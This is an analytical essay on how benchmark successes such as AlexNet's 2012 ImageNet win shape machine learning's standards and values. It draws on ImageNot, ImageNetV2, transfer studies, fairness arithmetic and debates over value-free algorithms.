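Machine learning researchers often describe themselves by the kind of model they work on, such as neural networks, decision trees or support vector machines. Dotan and Milli call these families model-types. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Researchers commit to a model-type. They expect it to do well on many problems and try to make progress by improving it.
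2. The commitment shapes which problems they work on, which solutions they try and which resources they want the field to have.
3. Model-types have different strengths, so calling one better than another requires a decision about which problems matter and how much data and computing a method may use.
4. People committed to different model-types would make that decision differently.
5. A famous success on a benchmark draws many researchers to the winning model-type, and they come to treat the conditions that suit it as the normal conditions for judging any method.

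Success on a benchmark can therefore change the standards researchers use to judge rival methods. Later wins under the new standards are partly a result of that change.

Dotan and Milli's main example is deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. These networks did very well at recognising images and less well at causal, logical and probabilistic reasoning, where other kinds of model were often better. Researchers committed to deep learning responded by trying to build networks that could reason causally. When a network fell short, they changed the number of layers or the function each unit applies, or blamed a shortage of data or computing power. Dotan and Milli compare this to the philosopher Imre Lakatos's observation that a Newtonian physicist whose prediction fails suspects the instruments long before the laws of motion.

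After researchers committed to neural networks, Google and Facebook released free software for building them, and Nvidia designed and advertised chips for training them. A student in 2018 would therefore have found neural networks much easier to try than most other methods, regardless of which suited the problem better.

The evidence for the first two premises is mostly examples like these. Dotan and Milli also mention that a leading conference in 2019 had at least seven workshops on deep learning. This evidence shows that such commitments exist, but not how many researchers have them or how firmly. The third premise is close to a point of logic. The argument depends most on the fifth, which needs historical evidence.

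Dotan and Milli connect the fourth premise to Kuhn's idea of incommensurability, the lack of a common measure between rival scientific frameworks. Kuhn meant that words can change their meaning between frameworks, as "mass" did between Newton and Einstein, and that scientists trained in different frameworks may see different things in the same observation. They may also disagree about which problems matter and what counts as solving them.

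Critics have mostly attacked the claim about meaning, which Dotan and Milli's argument doesn't need. A researcher who prefers support vector machines and one who prefers neural networks mean the same thing by "error rate" and can read each other's tables. But they can still disagree about whether error after training on a million examples is the right figure to compare.

### The 2012 contest

The official results, published by ImageNet (2012), confirm the margin. These are the best entries from each team, by top-5 error:

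| Team | Main method | Error |
|---|---|---|
| SuperVision, with extra ImageNet data | Neural network | 15.3% |
| SuperVision, with the supplied data only | Neural network | 16.4% |
| ISI (University of Tokyo) | Fisher vectors, linear classifiers | 26.2% |
| Oxford | Fisher vectors, support vector machines | 27.0% |
| XRCE/INRIA | Fisher vectors, support vector machines | 27.1% |
| University of Amsterdam | Colour descriptors, support vector machines | 29.6% |
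| LEAR-XRCE | Nearest class average | 34.5% |

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto made up the SuperVision team, and their network became known as AlexNet. The usually cited error rate of 16.4% comes from the entry that used only the contest's own training images, which makes it the fairer one to compare. It is almost ten percentage points below the runner-up's. With 100,000 test images, chance in the selection of test images accounts for only about a quarter of a point either way.

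The leading rival programs all worked in much the same way. They described small patches of each image using hand-designed features, combined the descriptions into a long list of numbers called a Fisher vector, and trained a simple classifier on the lists. AlexNet instead learned its own features from the raw colours of the pixels. It had 60 million adjustable parameters, nearly fifty for every training image, and took about a week to train on two graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once.

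In 2012, AlexNet's three best rivals finished within a percentage point of each other, and none beat the 2011 winner's error of 25.8%. The two years are not strictly comparable, because the organisers swapped in 90 dog breeds after the 2011 contest. But the new breeds did not decide the 2012 result. ImageNet, a later analysis of the contest, reports that AlexNet beat the runner-up on nearly all categories, so a different mix of the same classes would be very unlikely to change the winner.

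Other entries had strengths that the contest did not measure. LEAR-XRCE's program represented each category by the average of its images and assigned a new photograph to the category with the nearest average. In one version, the team used the 2010 contest's data to learn how to measure distance and the 2012 images only to compute the averages. That version had an error of 38.0%, and the team came last. But a program like this can add a new category almost immediately, which might matter a good deal to someone running a growing photo archive.

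That year's contest also had a task with much less data, in which programs had to tell dog breeds apart after training on about 20,500 images. Three teams entered, but SuperVision was not one of them, so the contest does not show how AlexNet would have done with less data.

The win was fair on the contest's terms, which the rivals had accepted. They had even designed ways to compress their Fisher vectors to handle so many images. Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman, who were on the Oxford team in 2012, published a neural network called VGG two years later. This suggests that people committed to a model-type can recognise defeat and switch, and that the disagreement in Dotan and Milli's fourth premise was mild in this case.

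The organisers had fixed the size of the dataset by 2010, before anyone had entered a deep neural network, so supporters of deep learning did not write the standard. The record better supports the narrower claim that the win made an existing standard much more important.

### Why this win had more effect than earlier ones

Deep networks had won computer vision contests before AlexNet. Jürgen Schmidhuber's team in Switzerland won four between May 2011 and 20 September 2012, the last of them ten days before the ImageNet result. Matthew Zeiler, who won at ImageNet in 2013, recalled that neural networks had also produced promising results in speech recognition shortly before, but that these "didn't take off publicly" as much.

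Dotan and Milli conclude that a win changes a field only if researchers expect the success to carry over to other problems. In an example they borrow from the history of optics, Newton's early theory concentrated on refraction and Huygens's on interference. An experiment on refraction could decide between the theories only for people who already thought refraction was the more important problem. Sutskever later said it had been clear to him that doing really well on ImageNet meant "you could solve image recognition".

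ImageNet's size was an important reason for this expectation. PASCAL VOC, the established contest, had 20 classes and 19,737 images in 2010. ImageNet had 1,000 classes and 1,461,406 images, about 74 times as many. Most of the extra images came from the extra classes, since the average number of images per class was only about 50% higher. For its first two years, ImageNet was only a "taster" event held alongside PASCAL VOC, and sceptics asked Jia Deng why anyone would attempt thousands of objects when programs could not yet recognise one well.

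People had good reason to be more impressed by success on 1,000 kinds of object than on 20. The winning margin may have mattered as much as the size of the dataset, and a single case is not enough to separate the two effects.

By 2014 nearly all the contest's entries were neural networks. Krizhevsky and his colleagues had written that their results could improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets", and many researchers came to agree. According to OpenAI figures that Dotan and Milli reproduce, the computing used in the most important training runs doubled about every two years before 2012, growing roughly 40% a year. Afterwards it doubled about every three and a half months, growing roughly elevenfold a year.

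Dotan and Milli give a good argument that better hardware did not make the new standard inevitable. Researchers worried about privacy or electricity could use the same powerful chips and still count a method's data and energy use against it. But Dotan and Milli rely on participants' recollections and the computing trend, and the trend shows what the leading projects used, and only indirectly how reviewers judged papers. A more direct test would be to count how many papers from before and after 2012 reported the resources used in training or accuracy with little data.

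If they are right, the change resembles the way physicists stopped treating the lack of a mechanism as a serious objection to Newton's theory of gravity. Needing a million labelled photographs would once have been a serious drawback in a method, but after 2012 researchers more often took it as a reason to collect them.

### Two error curves that cross

When two learning curves cross, the amount of training data decides which method wins. A pair of made-up formulas shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that after training on $n$ examples, two methods have these errors:

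$$E_A(n) = 0.20 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad E_B(n) = 0.05 + \frac{8}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The first number in each formula is the error that remains however much data the method gets. The second term is the extra error from having too few examples. Method A learns quickly but soon stops improving, while method B starts badly and ends up much better. The curves meet where

$$0.15 = \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}, \quad\text{so}\quad n = \left(\frac{7}{0.15}\right)^2 \approx 2{,}180.$$

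| Training examples | Error of A | Error of B | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.300 | 0.850 | A |
| 1,000 | 0.232 | 0.303 | A |
| 10,000 | 0.210 | 0.130 | B |
| 1,000,000 | 0.201 | 0.058 | B |

The two methods and the metric stay the same throughout. A is the better choice for diagnosing a rare disease from 1,000 scans, while B is better for sorting a million holiday photographs.

The size of the benchmark also affects what researchers try to improve. Suppose a team working on method B can halve either the permanent part of its error or the part due to scarce data. With a million examples, halving the permanent part lowers the error by 0.025 and halving the other part lowers it by only 0.004, so the first improvement helps about six times as much. With 1,000 examples, the reductions are 0.025 and 0.126, so the second helps about five times as much. After some years of work on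 the large benchmark, B will probably be further ahead there but not much better with little data. Standards can therefore reinforce themselves, as Dotan and Milli claim, even when everyone acts reasonably.

Researchers can get around this problem in real neural networks by fine-tuning, which means taking a network already trained on a large dataset and continuing to train it on a small one. In *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) tested 16 networks on 12 image datasets. Fine-tuning a network trained on ImageNet gave higher accuracy than training it from scratch in 189 of 192 cases, and the smallest dataset had only 2,040 training images. In the example, B would have done much of its learning before training on the small task, so A would win over a narrower range or not at all.

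Progress made with large datasets can therefore help people who have little data of their own. Somebody still has to collect the large dataset and pay for the first round of training, and fine-tuning helps most when the new images resemble the old ones. Kornblith and colleagues found that it helped little on two of the 12 datasets, one of car models and one of aircraft types.

### New photographs, nearly the same order

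ImageNet's particular photographs and categories may have determined which network designs succeeded. Researchers had also tested so many networks on the same images that they might have fitted their designs to those images by accident.

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNetV2 to test whether models had been accidentally fitted to the original test set. Existing models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on its 10,000 new photographs, but their ranking hardly changed. ResNet-152, a well-known network from 2015, ranked 21st on both test sets, and AlexNet ranked 64th on both.

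Each extra point of accuracy on the old test set went with about 1.1 extra points on the new one. If researchers had been fitting their designs to the old photographs, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy on the new ones, since those models came after years of repeated testing. The result is therefore good evidence that the gains were real. It is weaker evidence about ImageNet's content, because the new photographs had the same source, categories and kind of human checking, and Recht and colleagues did not retrain the models.

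### ImageNot

Salaudeen and Hardt asked whether researchers would have recognised the same advances if the field had used a very different dataset. To find out, they built ImageNot, which is close to ImageNet's size, with 1,000 classes and 1,000 training images per class, but as different as they could make it in other ways.

Salaudeen and Hardt adapted the caption-based method behind LAIONet and applied it to LAION-5B, a larger collection of 5.8 billion web images. They removed every caption noun that belonged to an ImageNet category, and they matched captions with definitions using RoBERTa, a language model that had never been trained on ImageNet. The resulting classes include "cleats" and "batter", and they do not cluster the way ImageNet's dog classes do. A network trained to distinguish the new dataset's images from ImageNet's was right 97% of the time.

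The ImageNot paper trained nine architectures (the layouts of networks before training), from AlexNet to designs of the early 2020s. It trained each from scratch on the ImageNot dataset, so that none could carry over anything learned from ImageNet's pictures.

A network's accuracy also depends on settings such as how fast it learns. An experimenter who knows the ImageNet ranking might keep adjusting a network until it ranks where expected. To prevent this, Salaudeen and Hardt set rules in advance. They adjusted the same few settings for every network, gave each the same number of attempts, started from the settings that had worked on ImageNet, and widened the search only if some network failed to train at all.

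The networks ranked in the same order on both datasets. From best to worst, they were EfficientNet V2, ConvNeXt, the Vision Transformer, ResNet-152, Inception V3, DenseNet-161, MobileNet V3, VGG-19 and AlexNet. Accuracy was much lower on ImageNot, ranging from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet. But on both datasets the best network got about one and a half times as many images right as AlexNet. When Salaudeen and Hardt plotted each network's improvement over AlexNet on one dataset against its improvement on the other, the points lay almost on a straight line, with a slope of 1.01 and a correlation of 0.99.

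This is strong evidence against the idea that ImageNet's dog categories, careful labels or tidy photographs steered the field towards these designs. Theoretical work from the same group supports this conclusion. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, when annotators are unreliable, the best policy for ranking models is to collect one noisy label per image, whereas ImageNet's builders paid for several votes on each.

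The exact match is probably partly luck, because some of the networks have very similar scores. Salaudeen and Hardt acknowledge that the error margins of similar models can overlap. When they blurred or cropped the test images, ConvNeXt overtook EfficientNet on both datasets. Starting from settings tuned for ImageNet may also have helped reproduce its ranking.

The choice of networks limits the result more. Salaudeen and Hardt chose influential, widely available architectures, which had become famous largely by doing well on ImageNet. A design that would have excelled on ImageNot but failed on ImageNet would probably never have become popular, so it could not be among the nine. The experiment shows that ImageNet's winners would also have counted as advances on ImageNot, but it can't rule out that ImageNot would have had winners of its own.

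### Five hundred random networks

An earlier experiment avoided this problem by using 500 randomly generated architectures from a common family of designs instead of famous networks. In *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?*, Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2021) trained each architecture from scratch on ImageNet and on eight other datasets. They compared the architectures' rankings across datasets using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

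| Dataset | Classes | Correlation with ImageNet | Correlation with ImageNet cut to a similar number of classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insects | 291 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 7 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| MLC2008 (coral reefs) | 9 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 100 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Concrete (cracks) | 2 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 10 | −0.10 | 0.45 |
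| Natural (landscapes and buildings) | 6 | −0.38 | 0.19 |
| Powerline (power cables) | 2 | −0.44 | 0.29 |

The average correlation with ImageNet was 0.19. For the three datasets with negative correlations, Tuggener and colleagues conclude that choosing a design by its ImageNet score would be worse than choosing at random. The result for Concrete means little, because almost all the networks detected nearly every crack.

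The last column shows how much the number of classes mattered. Tuggener and colleagues made smaller versions of ImageNet by deleting classes at random, leaving as few as two. Matching each dataset to the version with the nearest number of classes raised the average correlation to 0.51. Having 1,000 classes, as both ImageNet and ImageNot do, therefore favoured some designs over others.

The two experiments compared different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Tuggener and colleagues kept all 500 networks to about the same amount of computation, roughly a thirtieth of ResNet-152's, and trained them for only ten passes through ImageNet. Salaudeen and Hardt's settings specified between 90 and 600 passes through ImageNot, and the nine famous networks differ widely in size and training method. Both results could hold if large advances carry over from one dataset to another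 while the ranking of similar designs depends on the data.

### Datasets made for practical jobs

When networks are first trained on ImageNet, their ranking there carries over much better to at least some other datasets. Kornblith and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between a network's ImageNet accuracy and its average accuracy on 12 other datasets after fine-tuning. When they left the ImageNet network unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its output, the correlation was 0.99.

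The second figure holds only because they had first trained all the networks on ImageNet with the same settings. With networks downloaded from the internet, the relationship almost disappeared because of four training choices common in one family of networks. These choices changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point, but they hurt performance on the other datasets about as much as replacing the best of the 16 networks with the worst. Fine-tuning removed most of the damage, but researchers had still accepted a small gain on the benchmark without noticing the harm elsewhere.

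Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023), in *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, pointed out that all 12 of those datasets came from the web, like ImageNet. They chose six that people had collected for practical work, such as identifying animals in photos from automatic cameras, grading eye disease and spotting diseased cassava leaves. They fine-tuned 19 networks on each dataset, with extensive hyperparameter tuning.

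Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did better overall on the six datasets, but most of the gain came at lower ImageNet accuracies. Among networks that were at least 70% accurate on ImageNet, ten further points on ImageNet brought half a point or less on four of the datasets, about one point on images from the animal cameras, and about three on microscope images of proteins.

The line for the satellite images is probably flat because the networks had reached the limit of what the images allow, as every network scored 98% or more. They had not reached that limit on the eye scans. Varying the colours and angles of the training images raised the score by 0.03 on a scale that ends at 1. Using a network that was more accurate on ImageNet did not help, and with the same improvements ResNet-152 scored slightly below the smaller ResNet-50. The winners of a public competition on the same scans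 scored higher than both.

Freiesleben and Zezulka treat external validity as stability across the benchmarks relevant to a task, and someone has to decide which benchmarks those are. ImageNet's rankings hold up very well if recognising images means sorting web photographs into many classes, but they are a rough guide at best if it includes retinal scans and cassava leaves.

### Benchmarks made of several tasks

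Rankings are also less stable on benchmarks that combine several tasks into one score. *The Benchmark Lottery* (Dehghani, Tay and colleagues, 2021) examined SuperGLUE, a set of eight tests of language understanding, using the scores of about 55 models. It ranked the models on each of the 70 possible combinations of four tests. Across these rankings, six different models came first, and the top three places were filled in almost 60 different ways.

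They did the same for a set of 19 image tasks with 32 models. The ranking on a single task had an average correlation of about 0.60 with the overall ranking, which on this measure means the two agreed on the order of about four in five pairs of models. On some tasks the correlation was negative. Many of the models were variants of one another, so small differences could easily change their order. The result does not mean that a poor model can win by luck.

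A benchmark's tasks can also favour one type of model. Seven of the eight tasks in GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, require a model to compare two or more pieces of text. Dehghani and colleagues argue that this suits transformers, the networks behind today's language models, because they can relate every word in one text to every word in the other. They suggest that researchers might have put more work into other designs if GLUE had consisted of different but equally practical tasks. This is plausible but untested, since nobody has run an ImageNot experiment for GLUE.

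The same instability has appeared in recent language models. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes simulations with 1,000-question test sets in which changing the share of questions from each subject could reverse the order of two models, even when the overall ranking stayed much the same. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) cites several studies in which modest changes to the tasks produced different winners.

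Part of the trouble is that companies train language models on different data, so some have seen far more material like the test than others. In *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, Hardt compares such a model to a weaker student who has prepared better for the exam. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) proposes giving every model some practice on the task before testing it. Model rankings on two sets of mathematics problems disagreed noticeably before the practice and agreed much better afterwards. Training every network from scratch on ImageNot served a similar purpose.

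Hardt writes that the stability of the ImageNet era does not extend to benchmarks that combine many tasks, where adding a few weak models to the comparison can change how the best ones rank.

### What ImageNot leaves untested

ImageNot answers an objection about ImageNet's content, but it deliberately keeps the test conditions that Dotan and Milli mainly object to. In the example with two error curves, this is like replacing all the pictures and comparing A with B at a million examples again. B should win both times, but neither comparison would show which method is better at 1,000 examples.

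When Kornblith and colleagues trained their 16 networks from scratch, accuracy on the five larger datasets, which had roughly 20,000 to 76,000 training images, had a correlation of 0.86 with ImageNet accuracy. On the seven datasets with fewer than 10,000 training images, the correlation was 0.29 and not statistically significant. This suggests that the amount of data affects the ranking, but the small datasets also differed in content, so size may not be the whole explanation.

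All of these networks, like the nine in ImageNot, are the same type of model. The claim about 2012 concerns neural networks and their rivals, so testing it would mean training both on, say, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and a million images, and recording the computation used as well as the accuracy. If neural networks won at every dataset size and every level of computation, the move to larger datasets would not have been unfair to their rivals. If the ranking changed with dataset size, the field's choice of size would have helped decide the winner.

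Recht and colleagues included one older method, based on Fisher vectors, but only at ImageNet's full size. It came last on both test sets, with 35% accuracy on the original images against AlexNet's 57%. However, they wrote the program themselves because they could find no public code that matched the 2012 results, and their version scored 17 points below the published figure. Anyone who wanted to rerun the 2012 contest with less data would first need a working version of the runner-up's method.

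## Which social values the standards favour

Dotan and Milli argue that judging methods by their accuracy after training with plenty of data and computation concentrates power in rich organisations, raises energy use and encourages the mass collection of personal data. Parts of this argument follow from the definition of the score. Other parts describe tendencies, and several depend on prices, laws and who owns the computers.

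"Promote" is a suitable verb for such effects. Ratti and Russo (2024) say in *Science and values* that a scientific method "promotes" a value instead of causing it, because other things also affect whether people endorse the value.

### Computing power

If a leaderboard ranks methods by accuracy alone, two equally accurate methods tie even if one needed a thousand times as much computing. The ranking therefore gives no credit for using less computing, but that alone doesn't give anyone an advantage.

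If extra computing power improves accuracy and some organisations can afford much more of it than others, those organisations will tend to rank higher. Both conditions can change. A university team won the ImageNet competition in 2012 with AlexNet, but the rapid growth in computing since then has presumably put the top of the rankings out of reach for most university teams.

Dotan and Milli quote a 2019 paper by Emma Strubell and colleagues on how the need for large computers affects language research. Strubell and her colleagues write that people with good ideas but no such computers have to work on something else, that groups with money attract more of it, and that poorer groups end up renting computers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. These are informed judgments rather than measurements.

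Evidence from 2025 fits the prediction. Of the eleven developers whose announcements Baack and colleagues studied, ten were companies and the other was the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. Singh and colleagues found no academic laboratories testing private versions of models on Chatbot Arena. These findings show who competes near the top, but they don't show that the price of computing keeps others out, because companies also have products to advertise and larger staffs.

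Dotan and Milli then argue that the need for computing power centralises power more generally. They borrow an example from the philosopher Kevin Elliott about vitamin A deficiency, which blinds or kills hundreds of thousands of people a year. One remedy is "golden rice", which is genetically modified to contain the vitamin. Another is to encourage people to eat local crops that already contain it. Even if golden rice were cheap, people would rely on its suppliers, probably for pesticides and fertiliser too. In the same way, Dotan and Milli say, methods that need special chips create dependence on the companies that make or own those chips, whatever the chips cost.

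They are right that low prices do not remove dependence. But how much power a supplier gains depends on whether its customers can go elsewhere, so this link could change with the market for chips. Trained models that anyone can download also weaken the link, because a small group can fine-tune one without paying for the original training. The group then depends on whoever published the model, though much less than if it had to rent the model by the hour.

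### Energy and personal data

The link to energy is closer to arithmetic. If a training run needs $C$ operations, the chips perform $\eta$ operations per unit of energy, and the electricity supply releases $\kappa$ units of carbon dioxide per unit of energy, then

$$\text{energy} = \frac{C}{\eta}, \qquad \text{emissions} = \frac{C}{\eta}\,\kappa.$$

With the same chips and the same electricity, doubling the computing doubles the emissions. More efficient chips can offset some of the growth. If the computing for a leading run, $C$, grows elevenfold in a year while chips become 40% more efficient, the run's energy use still grows nearly eightfold. Emissions also depend on the source of electricity, so a laboratory that runs on hydroelectric power can use a lot of energy and emit little.

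Dotan and Milli cite an estimate by Strubell and colleagues that training one especially large model released over three times as much carbon as an average car does in its lifetime. The estimate is from 2019 and is for an extreme case, so it is a poor guide to emissions from typical research then or from training a leading model now.

A benchmark's rules determine whether it rewards mass data collection. If every entrant must train on the same supplied images, collecting more gives no advantage. The 2012 ImageNet contest also accepted entries trained on additional data, and AlexNet's team did slightly better with extra images. Companies that build language models now choose their own training data, so they have an ongoing reason to gather more.

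Large datasets threaten privacy when they record where people go, what they click on or how fast their hearts beat, but not when they contain only photographs of birds. Dotan and Milli cite a 2009 House of Lords report, which warned that mass surveillance can erode privacy and with it the freedom that democracy depends on.

They also point out that some groups appear in the available data much more than others. In 2019 an anonymous programmer released DeepNude, an app that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude. Its creator said it worked only on women because nude pictures of women were easier to find online. The case shows how existing data can shape what people build, but it has little to do with benchmarks, since the programmer didn't build the app to score well on one.

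### What accuracy takes for granted

Even among competitors with equal resources, ranking by accuracy raises the question of which information a program may use. American law forbids acting on some accurate predictions. According to a 2016 report by the Federal Trade Commission, a lender may not offer single people worse terms than married people, even if the data show that single people repay less reliably. An employer may not disfavour a protected group on the grounds that its members are more likely to leave within five years.

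Dotan and Milli add a case from the philosophical literature. The historian John Hope Franklin was hosting a party for his Presidential Medal of Freedom, and every other black man on the premises was a uniformed attendant. A woman handed Franklin her coat check ticket and told him to fetch her coat. Her guess was statistically reasonable, yet most people think she wronged him. The philosopher Renée Bolinger argues that the harm accumulates, because people who are constantly assumed to be staff find it harder to be recognised as having authority.

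Dotan and Milli conclude that accuracy itself carries values. The examples support the slightly weaker claim that treating the most accurate model as the best one is a value judgement, because it means deciding that nothing else about the model's predictions matters as much. One can measure how often a model is right without endorsing any values.

Accuracy also counts every error equally. Suppose a program must decide whether to flag a patient for further tests, and the patient has the disease with probability $p$. If a false alarm costs $c_{\text{alarm}}$ and a missed case costs $c_{\text{miss}}$, flagging has the lower expected cost when

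$$p > \frac{c_{\text{alarm}}}{c_{\text{alarm}} + c_{\text{miss}}}.$$

If missing a disease is only as bad as a false alarm, a diagnostic program should flag patients whose chance of being ill is above 50%, which is also the rule that maximises accuracy. If missing the disease is 19 times as bad, the threshold should be 5%. A program tuned for accuracy would still classify a patient with a 30% chance of being ill as healthy.

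Johnson makes a similar point in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*, where she writes that "there's no such thing as accuracy neat". How much accuracy is enough depends on what a program is used for. A program that detects people 75% of the time would be tolerable for switching on office lights but unacceptable for a self-driving car.

Her main example is COMPAS, a program that gives American judges a score for how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined more than seven thousand uses of it and found that black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be wrongly labelled future criminals. Computer scientists then showed that three reasonable ideas of fairness conflict: a warning should be equally reliable for both groups, the program should wrongly flag the same share of people who don't reoffend in each group, and it should miss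 the same share of reoffenders in each.

The conflict follows from counting. Let $b$ be the share of a group that reoffends, $v$ the share of flagged people who do, and $m$ the share of reoffenders whom the program misses. Then the share of harmless people whom it wrongly flags is

$$\frac{b}{1-b}\cdot\frac{1-v}{v}\cdot(1-m).$$

If $v$ and $m$ are the same for two groups but $b$ differs, the result must differ too, unless the program never flags a harmless person or catches no reoffenders at all. Here are two invented groups of 1,000 people:

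| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 (60%) | 120 (60%) |
| Harmless people flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Share of warnings that are right | 75% | 75% |
| Share of harmless people wrongly flagged | 20% | 5% |

The program is 79% accurate overall, but a harmless person in group A is four times as likely to be flagged, a disparity that overall accuracy doesn't measure. A leaderboard could also report the other figures, but someone would still have to decide which one determines the ranking. The labels are also a problem, because data on reoffending usually record arrests, which depend on where the police look.

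Finally, people give up other values for accuracy. Dotan and Milli observe that someone who puts accuracy first will try to make a deep network easier to scrutinise, while someone who needs reasons for a model's decisions may use a decision tree instead. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML*, a philosophical survey of which values should influence machine learning, mentions a conflict between accuracy and security. Fine-tuning a network improves its accuracy, but an attack that fools the original network can then fool the tuned one. Both conflicts tend to occur, but a better method might ease them.

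### The values in a hundred influential papers

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) inferred the field's priorities from what researchers praise in their papers. They studied the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They chose highly cited papers because these both reflect a field's values and serve as models for later work, much like Kuhn's exemplars.

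Six researchers read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper and marked every sentence that presented some quality as desirable. They began with a list of seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier literature, so that they would not miss these. They tried the list on ten papers, adding new values as they met them and discussing each case until they agreed, and then worked through the whole set. They marked more than 3,500 sentences and identified 59 values.

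The most common values were performance (96% of papers), generalisation to new data (89%), building on past work (88%), quantitative evidence (85%), efficiency (84%) and novelty (77%). No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons.

The team also graded how far each paper connected its work to a need in society. Of the papers, 68% mentioned no such need, 17% named one without explaining the connection, 11% gave some explanation, and 4% gave a rigorous one. Only one paper discussed possible harm, and one other mentioned it in passing.

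The share of papers with at least one author from a company rose from 24% in 2008 and 2009 to 55% in 2018 and 2019. If funding counts as well as employment, the share with corporate ties nearly doubled to 79%, while the share with university ties fell to 81%. The figure for the largest technology companies rose from 21% to 66%, but Birhane and colleagues describe it in one place as a share of all the papers and in another as a share of those with corporate ties. If the second description is right, about half of the later papers had ties to the largest companies.

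Two people independently marked 40% of the papers. They agreed 87% of the time on whether a value was present, but scored only 0.45 out of 1 on a measure that allows for chance agreement. This is probably because most values are absent from most papers, so two readers can often agree just by marking nothing. Agreement on the order of the values was better, at 0.80 on a similar scale. The broad ranking is therefore fairly reliable, though the exact percentages are less so.

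The high count for efficiency complicates Dotan and Milli's argument. Researchers have not forgotten efficiency, since 84% of influential papers praise speed, low cost, or modest use of data or memory. But a paper can praise efficiency in its text and still rank methods by accuracy in its results table. A team can also use a more efficient method to train a larger model on the same budget, so valuing efficiency does not necessarily reduce the computing used.

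Birhane and colleagues go further and conclude that researchers define the leading values in ways that tend to centralise power. They base this conclusion on their reading of the passages, not on the counts. Ravit Dotan co-wrote both papers, so the second is not an independent test of the first.

Counting statements shows what authors thought worth telling reviewers in a short paper. A mathematician who proves a result about learning may care a great deal about justice and see no reason to mention it, and a paper that promises to help hospitals may not help any. A company's name on a paper does not show that the company changed the research, since it may have hired people who already worked on the subject. The sample also ends in 2019 and covers only highly cited papers, which may differ from ordinary ones.

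### Whether a learning algorithm can be value-free

Philosophers have asked whether machine learning could be free of values even in principle. Johnson imagines a superhuman engineer, immune to greed and worldly pressure, and argues that even such an engineer could not build a value-free algorithm for real use. Data never determine a single conclusion about new cases, so every learning program needs further assumptions. Her opponents say the engineer should choose these assumptions by epistemic values alone, such as accuracy and simplicity.

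Part of her answer is Longino's argument that such values can have social content. When American regulators approved the sleeping pill Ambien in 1992, the recommended dose was the same for men and women, because the trials had not accounted for average differences in metabolism. Twenty years later, researchers found that doctors were prescribing women nearly twice as much as they should, and that many women were still impaired when they drove the next morning. Treating all patients alike was simpler, but in a society that took men as the standard case, this simplicity harmed women.

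Johnson's other answer extends Rudner's argument about the consequences of being wrong. A defender can reply, as Jeffrey did for science, that COMPAS only reports a probability and the judge makes the decision. Johnson points to studies in which scores like these swayed judges' rulings. She also notes that people use most machine learning programs to classify things and automate decisions, not just to report probabilities.

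Dotan (2020), in *Theory Choice, Non-epistemic Values, and Machine Learning*, tries to reach a similar conclusion from the "no free lunch" theorem, a mathematical result. Suppose a program must label each of three new images as a 3 or an 8. There are eight possible sets of correct answers. If all eight are equally likely regardless of the training data, any set of guesses will get one and a half right on average, so no method beats any other. Dotan concludes that accuracy gives no reason to prefer one theory over another without further assumptions, and that non-epistemic values are the natural way to fill the gap.

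The weak point is the assumption that all eight answers are equally likely. If they were, past examples would reveal nothing about new ones, but past examples of handwriting do. Sikorski and Liu (2025), in *Non-epistemic Values and the Automation of Science*, deny that the theorems show all hypotheses to have the same average expected error. Sterkenburg, in *Values in Machine Learning*, accepts that every method needs assumptions but points out that engineers can choose them for epistemic reasons.

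Sterkenburg's example is a network that Yann LeCun and colleagues built in 1989 to read handwritten postcodes. They used their knowledge of shapes to make the network more likely to be right, designing it so that a pattern detector useful in one part of an image would also work in others. That reason for the design is not a social one, even if the project as a whole had a social motive, such as automating the post.

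But Sterkenburg thinks engineers still need other judgments. The team wanted few mistakes, but it could not train the network directly on the number of mistakes, because that number changes in jumps rather than smoothly as the network changes. Instead, it used the squared difference between the network's outputs and the right answers, which was convenient, though the evidence did not require it. Sterkenburg leaves open whether such practical choices belong with ethical and social values. On this account, calling an algorithm value-laden says something about its designers' choices.

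Sikorski and Liu defend value-free science more strongly. Their example is the Robot Scientist, a machine described in 2004 that proposes hypotheses, runs experiments and interprets the results. They argue that only epistemic values affect how it builds and tests hypotheses. If they are right, testing can proceed without social values once people have settled the question and the rules, but people may still need social values to settle those.

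Benchmarks could still carry values even if Johnson is wrong that learning algorithms cannot be value-free. People choose what to measure and how much weight to give the result, and her critics also locate values in those choices. Someone who disagrees with Johnson about algorithms can still agree that nobody had to rank image classifiers by accuracy alone.

The claim does need a reason to think that evidence cannot settle the choice of measure. Phillips-Brown (2023) gives one in *Algorithmic neutrality*, in an argument about search engines. One web page about hurricanes might explain in detail how they form and describe an obscure storm, while another explains little but covers Hurricane Katrina, which more people want to read about. Relevance has several dimensions, and the concept itself doesn't determine how much each should count, so a search engine that has to rank one page first must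 get the weights from somewhere else.

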